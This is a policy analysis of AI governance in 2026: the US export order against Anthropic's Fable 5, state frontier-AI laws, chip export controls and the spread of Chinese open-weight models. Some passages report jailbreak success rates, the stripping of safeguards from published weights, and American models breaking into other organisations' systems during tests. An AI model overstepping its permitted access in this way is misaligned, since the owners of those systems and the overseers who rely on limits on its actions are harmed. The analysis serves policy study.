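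Some critics suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded to that refusal by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling makes the suspicion more credible, but it concerned a different department and a different measure. The Commerce Department also withdrew its controls within three weeks, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit a new model in the same month. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why officials lost patience so quickly, but it doesn't easily explain the whole policy.

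The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring the government to give Congress a written finding within 48 hours of such an order, and having the order expire after 30 days without new evidence. The June controls would have ended before the 30 days were up. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it and legislators could have compared it with the tests on other models. Rasser goes further and calls for a new agency to review the security of AI models, with powers milder than a complete shutdown.

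### Why it worked everywhere at once

No regulator outside the US has had a comparable effect on a frontier model. Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, could block Grok only within their own borders. Lutnick's letter cut off access to Fable 5 in every country on the evening it arrived. Because of the order, Fable 5 also came back with the new classifier, which applies to customers worldwide.

The US government can threaten an American developer with greater losses than the EU can. The developer in the earlier example earned 100 in the EU and 300 elsewhere, so a European ban could cost it 100. An American order can put all 400 at risk, and the people who would have to disobey it live within reach of American prosecutors. A company can leave a foreign market and keep operating, but it could not move a laboratory out of its home country in 90 minutes.

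Part of the worldwide effect was accidental, because Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no nationality check. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, presumably to comply with such orders. If it can identify users' nationality next time, it could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. Washington would then face less political opposition when using the same power, while users abroad would be no better protected.

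The threat also influenced OpenAI, which had received no such letter. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show officials their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The threat of restrictions makes this scheme voluntary mainly in name. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

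### What stayed available

Lutnick's letter covered two hosted models from one company. OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs, including to foreigners. Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, comes from a Chinese developer outside American jurisdiction, and nobody can recall its published weights. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation. The order therefore did little to keep these abilities from a foreign intelligence service.

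The order may have helped security by giving officials time to check that Fable 5 did not expose Mythos 5's hacking abilities, which other models lacked. Controlling one company was enough for that purpose as long as nobody else had a similar model. CEPA expected Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months. Once they do, an American restriction can be effective only if China imposes one too and developers in both countries keep the weights of such models private.

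### The cost to allies

US allies lost access as well as adversaries. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost Fable 5. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders all called for "AI sovereignty". Attal likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

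The European Commission responded more mildly. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technology of its own. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for European computing power and frontier research because the risk of Washington cutting off a service was no longer hypothetical.

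Researchers disagreed about whether Europe can end its dependence on US models by building its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", meaning a joint European investment like the one that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by trade threats. But a company that obeys its own government's export order usually cannot deliver what it promised, so the trade threats would have to be aimed at Washington, not at Anthropic.

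The order strengthened an existing push for technological sovereignty in the EU. The European Commission had proposed a package of laws on the subject on 3 June, nine days before the letter. One of them aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. But the Commission had not settled how to pay for the package, and only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European suppliers. A European replacement for an American frontier model is therefore years away, if it comes at all.

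Still, the United States could lose leverage by repeating the order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. A hospital or bank can protect itself by keeping a somewhat weaker open-weight model as a backup on its own servers, where no foreign official can switch it off. Each customer that does this slightly reduces the effect of the next order, much as substitutes weaken controls on chips.

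### Three state laws

American states have regulated developers more slowly and predictably. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The laws apply to every developer above a certain size, and companies can read them before they take effect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) give the main terms.

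| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

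A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it looks for severe risks in its models and what it will do about them. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is tiny for a company of that size, so the law's influence will depend more on publicity and the risk of further violations.

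The states let developers design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence, so officials can check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify". The approach suits a field in which companies know much more than legislators, though it also lets a company set itself modest standards. Illinois's audits address part of that problem, because an outsider will examine what the company has done, but they cannot help much if the company commits to little in its framework.

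Other countries can use some of this for free. A regulator in Kenya or Brazil can read a framework that a developer published for California, ask whether the developer followed it, and require the same document from developers outside the United States. Incident reports are less useful abroad because companies send them to state officials, who decide what to share, and because the definition of a critical incident is narrow, as the Hugging Face case showed. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but those governments will need their own laws or agreements to get them.

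The state laws do not take a model away from anyone, so foreigners can accept them more easily. They also put much less pressure on a developer than Lutnick did. California can learn how a company manages its risks and penalise it for breaking the law, but a dangerous model could spread widely before that process ends. Congress may also override the states. According to the law firm Chamberlain, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that appeared in June, would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

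### The White House Accord

The federal government has meanwhile preferred promises from companies to legislation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House announced a timetable on 3 December. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

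The Accord covers more of the American industry than the June order did, and the auditors could arrive more than a year before Illinois requires them. If they make a laboratory change how it tests or secures its models, users in other countries will benefit too. But foreign governments have no say in choosing the auditors and no right to see their findings. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses a voluntary document that the White House and leading developers released that autumn. The article welcomes the move toward self-regulation but says important questions remain open.

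The Accord is voluntary, so missing a deadline is not in itself an offence. But the signatories know that Commerce can send another letter, and that possibility may do more than the Accord's text to keep them on schedule. It is less reassuring for foreign customers, because another letter could cut off their access.

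## US controls on advanced chips, 2022 to 2026

The AI Act gives the EU little influence over a Chinese developer that can do without European customers, and the June order did not apply to Chinese models. But Chinese developers need chips, and the best chips depend on American technology. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies have kept producing competitive models, partly with smuggled chips and partly with chips they rent in other countries.

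### Why chips give a state leverage

Unlike research papers and model weights, which can cross a border in seconds, advanced chips are physical goods. Almost all the leading ones depend on a few American designers and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to project patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

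A country that wants to do without American chips has to replace several of these steps at once. China has capable chip designers, notably Huawei, but its leading manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, adds that China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

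Restricting the supply of chips also works on developers that no foreign regulator can fine. DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy, so it could tell the Italian authorities that European law did not apply to it. A chip shortage, however, affects the company wherever its customers live.

### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

A chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States. Washington claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. For AI chips the rule has three parts:

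- The chip must be powerful enough to fall under the controls.
- It must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.
- It must be going to a destination that the rule covers. For advanced computing chips, that now means anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

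An Nvidia B300 shows how this works in practice:

1. Nvidia's engineers design the chip in California, using American software.
2. TSMC makes the silicon in Taiwan. Some of its equipment comes from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so both the design and the factory bring the chip under the rule.
3. Another company builds the chip into a server and sells it to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026 the seller has needed an American licence, unless the buyer qualifies for an exclusion for companies with US headquarters.
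4. The data centre rents the server to Alibaba, a Chinese company. If it supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, the supplier of the chips needs a licence for that use too.

The last two steps match a case The New York Times reported, in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

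The rule can also cover a chip designed entirely in China, if TSMC makes it with American machines. The United States used it this way against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

American officials need Taiwan's consent to inspect a factory there, but they can cut off its supply of American machines, spare parts and software. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs those supplies more than it needs any Chinese customer. Allied governments defied Washington's 1982 controls on Soviet gas equipment, but they have mostly negotiated over the chip controls. Their companies depend heavily on American suppliers, and some of the governments share Washington's worries about China.

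### Controls, workarounds and reversals

| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, which also covered the H800 | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | The government announced in May that it would not enforce it |
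| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | The government allowed sales again that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | The government approved large sales to Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Congress considered going further |

The first controls covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chip to China as the H800, and developers found ways to train models despite the slower connections. The 2023 rules closed this gap by removing connection speed from the criteria. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the weakness of the original controls in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

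The rules also extended the licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Another provision required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips stayed outside China.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have been able to buy chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and China and other embargoed countries would have remained shut out. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Industry and allied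 governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule just before the deadline. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

In the meantime, companies disagreed about which parts of the older rules still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement that had caused the confusion, BIS issued guidance that such sales needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023, so the guidance added no new restriction.

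The administration also deliberately loosened the controls. From 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China and began to judge each application separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure of computing power. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration went on to approve huge sales to Chinese companies.

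China has also used its control over key supplies. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and claimed authority over some foreign products containing Chinese material. Within weeks the two governments suspended both measures for a year, which Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes as an exchange. A country that controls an essential input can therefore lose part of its advantage if a rival controls another.

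### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries.

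The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If these chips ran at 40 percent of that speed during training, they would need a little over six months to reach 10²⁵ calculations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. They would need about 50 years to match the estimated training computation of GPT-6 Astra. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for small projects, but not enough at any one site to train a frontier model in a useful time.

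An operator could try to spread the work over several sites, so the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Because the limit applies to each site or linked group, a developer could still rent a little computing power from each of many unconnected operators. That would help it serve customers or run experiments, but would be less useful for one large training run, which needs constant communication between chips.

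The November rule avoids much of the legal doubt about the June order against Anthropic because it controls the supply of a chip for a particular use, not remote use itself. Its legal basis is weaker for chips already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators who want more American chips. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute.

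The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Local companies now need a US licence to buy hardware that qualifying US companies can install in the same countries without one. Some Asian data centres have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times.

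### Three bills in Congress

In early December, Congress was considering three more restrictions as part of the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got the measure into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July. The Chip Security Act aims to make diverted chips easier to trace, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt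 American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. Two weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a ban on Blackwell chips would still allow H200 sales. A law would mainly stop a president from trading away the Blackwell ban in a future deal with Beijing.

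### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls. Epoch AI attributes about a third of China's AI compute to smuggling. If its figure for China includes those chips, removing them would raise the ratio to nearly 11 to 1, roughly matching the study's figure.

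All these estimates are uncertain because smuggling is hidden. The estimates by country also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers can use. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, which gives some idea of the scale of smuggling. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, that would be about 50,000 chips. In an interview, Amodei gave the same number as an estimate of DeepSeek's whole stock in early 2025, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. He argued that export controls could never stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but could stop it from getting a million.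 The Supermicro case is consistent with that claim, though a few more operations of the same size would make a substantial difference.

Enforcement has been slow. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted shipments of American technology to seven Southeast Asian firms, including Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, over suspected diversion. International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reports that legislators asked why the restrictions had taken so long.

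Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. According to an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. The percentage would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same, so the drop does not mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. The figures also compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but Chinese developers need only enough for themselves.

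The Business Times offers the most direct evidence of an effect on Chinese models. People familiar with the matter said that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5. A source blamed the delay partly on American companies' efforts to stop others from learning from their models' outputs, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

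Moonshot's figure is a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose. A company may also exaggerate the harm to try to get the rule changed. But the forecast suggests that a well-known Chinese developer has no ready domestic substitute for the chips it rents. Chinese executives quoted by Anthropic also call the shortage of computing power a main constraint.

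The effect on finished models has been much smaller than the difference in hardware. In May 2026, after three and a half years of controls, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". Without the controls, the lead could have been shorter or disappeared, but nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed in that case.

### What the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan had to do

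Chip controls would not have held for long if China could have bought the machines to make its own chips. American companies make much of this equipment, but the Dutch company ASML and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon make the lithography machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had refused since 2019 to license exports of EUV machines to China, but China could still buy DUV machines when Washington imposed its own equipment controls in October 2022.

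Japan's restrictions on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch restrictions on the more advanced DUV machines followed in September. Chinese factories stocked up before the restrictions took effect. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Some of these deliveries filled older orders, so the delay does not explain the whole increase. The Netherlands extended its controls to two older DUV models only in September 2024.

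In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made without EUV. SMIC had probably bought the necessary machines before any of the new controls, so faster allied action would not have prevented that chip, but it could have limited how many more of these chips SMIC could make. The machines also need spare parts and maintenance, which Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to cut off.

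Washington has pressed its allies with threats and exemptions. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act would increase the pressure. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). South Korea has its own reason for caution, because Samsung and SK Hynix run factories in China. Both companies used to have a standing authorisation for shipments of chipmaking tools but now need annual American licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by Introl, a data-centre contractor.

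In Taiwan, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but an intermediary later deceived it into making chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. American officials told the think tank CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the processors' main silicon pieces this way. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, on American orders, and Taiwan put Huawei on its own export blacklist in June 2025. Under American rules, advanced chips now count as data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule makes this harder to show when the US government has not approved the chip's designer.

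These countries control how many chips China can make, while Malaysia and its neighbours influence how many China can smuggle or rent. The Business Times reports that Malaysia planned to alert its data centres to the companies on the American blacklist. For the controls to work, Malaysian authorities would also have to find out who is behind each customer, although Malaysia earns money from these data centres and did not write the rules.

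### The dispute over what a lead is for

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are equally matched, neither can risk slowing down. He said that if America is two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its own models safe and still be ahead. He prefers to gain this lead through chip controls rather than faster American development, because speeding up leaves less time for care. Anthropic also argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety when the United States has a large advantage. The company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially if they fell behind.

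The US lead over China has so far been shorter than the one Amodei described. If it is only several months, a six-month pause could use up all of it. A lead over China also does not stop American developers such as OpenAI and Google from racing each other. Amodei answers that a government can bind all the companies in its country with the same law. But Congress has not passed such a law, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

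Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell to China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but expects the decisive period for AI to end by 2030. Anthropic adds that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, so the controls did not start the drive for self-sufficiency. The controls have probably strengthened that drive, since a Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has more reason to buy an inferior local chip. Sales of older chips can reduce that incentive, but they also give Chinese developers more computing power now.

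Scarcity also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently, which reduces the effect of the controls but does not cancel it. DeepSeek trained models well on weakened chips, and in November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. Anthropic argues that better methods multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments. American developers can also adopt published Chinese methods and run them on more chips.

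The controls' effect on cooperation is harder to judge. Amodei had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety, but that meeting took place after the controls had begun, so it isn't evidence of how the officials would have responded without them. A government that is behind may welcome an agreement that restrains the leader, but it may also suspect that the agreement would make its disadvantage permanent, especially if the leader says its goal is to stay ahead.

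The chip controls may lead a developer to build a less capable and therefore less dangerous model, but they do not require the developer to test that model or protect it from misuse. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In American government tests, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. American laboratories had far more computing power, but their models still broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

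The United States could try to use its chips to change safety practices by making tests of a buyer's models a condition of a licence. The conditions Baker McKenzie lists for H200 sales cover whether enough chips remain for American customers, independent testing in the United States, who the buyer is, and who might use the chips remotely. They do not include safety tests of the models the buyer trains.

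## Chinese open-weight models: what happens once weights are published

American chip controls limit the computing power Chinese developers can get, but do not stop them from giving away the models they finish. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) all publish the weights of leading models. By late 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by a few months, and American companies were running the Chinese models on their own servers without paying the developers.

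### What a developer gives up by publishing

The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, block answers, fix faulty safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can usually reverse that training and share the altered model.

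Some published models have few safeguards to remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but British and American government institutes had similar results when they jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It helped with offensive hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

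Developers can build in sturdier protection before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons, and their models withstood much more tampering than models with safeguards added later. The method suits knowledge found in a limited set of documents. It is harder to use against hacking, because a model that writes good software needs to know much of what an attacker knows.

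### Blocking a service and stopping a model

Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek did not reach copies of the model on other people's machines. To stop those copies, a government would have to regulate the websites that distribute them, the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them, and their users.

Cloud companies are probably the easiest of these to regulate. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, so most users of the largest models need rented or specialised servers. A country can forbid its own cloud companies from offering a particular model. But a criminal can rent servers in another country, and users do not need large servers for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within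 a year.

South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to revise its privacy policy in 2025, but influence over the company's app does not help against an attacker who has the model's weights. In September and October 2026, intruders broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

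### How far the models have spread

Alibaba said in September 2025 that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 derivatives, which are models adapted from the originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper by Longpre and colleagues from the same year, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of recent downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American ones. These figures are a year old, and downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a company can serve millions of customers from a single download.

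The best evidence about American companies comes from an investigation by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who published their findings on 20 November 2026. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
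- DoorDash downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.
- Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

The lack of payments makes the trend hard to measure and regulate. It will not show up in spending data, and a ban on doing business with Alibaba would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen. Running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China, as the committees acknowledged.

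Derivatives are even harder to trace, because a company can rename a model and build it into another product. In March 2026, Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it had not mentioned at launch. A hospital or bank could buy software that contains a Chinese model without knowing it.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is across the economy, and the committees chose them because they were known users. The chairs also had a political point to make. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its headline of trying to get American firms "addicted". But the companies' reasons were commercial. The chairs themselves found that Chinese models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model offered all three. In AISI's tests, one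 long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How many months behind

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by scoring both on the same tests and comparing dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open leader, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

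The lag grew by 29 days because 29 days passed without a better open model. An open model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released. If a model starts two months behind and nobody publishes a better open one for four months, the lag averages four months over that period and reaches six before it falls again.

Epoch AI averages over these ups and downs. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The average rises to six months if the open model must have a higher estimated score than the closed one, not just a score that is statistically hard to distinguish from it.

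*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index of hacking tests. AISI measured a lag in hacking ability of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It compared newer models in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). CAISI, the US government's testing centre, publishes its own estimates of overall ability.

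| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by early December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | Nearly 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Daily leader, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
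| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

Most of these figures probably understate the real gap between open and closed models. Closed developers keep some of their strongest models private. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers train harder for public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise describes closed models as more robust than open models with similar scores.

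The House chairs concluded that people can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. They based this on GLM-5.3, which Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, a restricted model it had announced five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The bigger change in 2026 was in how much damage a model five months behind the frontier could do. AISI found that the lag had "broadly held" while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

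### What eight months would buy

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January, and a law requires its developer to keep that ability from the public. Suppose also that open-weight developers, whom the law does not bind, are eight months behind, which is the gap CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Around 1 September, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability and no effective safeguard.

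The law has delayed attackers' access to this one ability by eight months. A more dangerous ability that appears in March will reach them in November, so the law postpones their access to each new ability without preventing it.

Defenders can use the time to find the flaws such a model could exploit, if they have access to the restricted one. All the durations in this example are invented except the three months, which is how long the EU's cybersecurity agency waited for Mythos 5 after Anthropic's selected partners got it.

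| Task | Late access | Immediate access |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the restricted model | 3 months | 0 |
| Find and confirm the flaws | 2 months | 2 months |
| Write and test the fixes | 2 months | 2 months |
| Get users to install them | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 10 months | 7 months |

Defenders with immediate access finish a month before the open model arrives, while those with late access leave users exposed for two months. If the lag is five months, which is closer to AISI's latest result, both groups finish too late, so a government should plan for the shortest plausible lag rather than the average.

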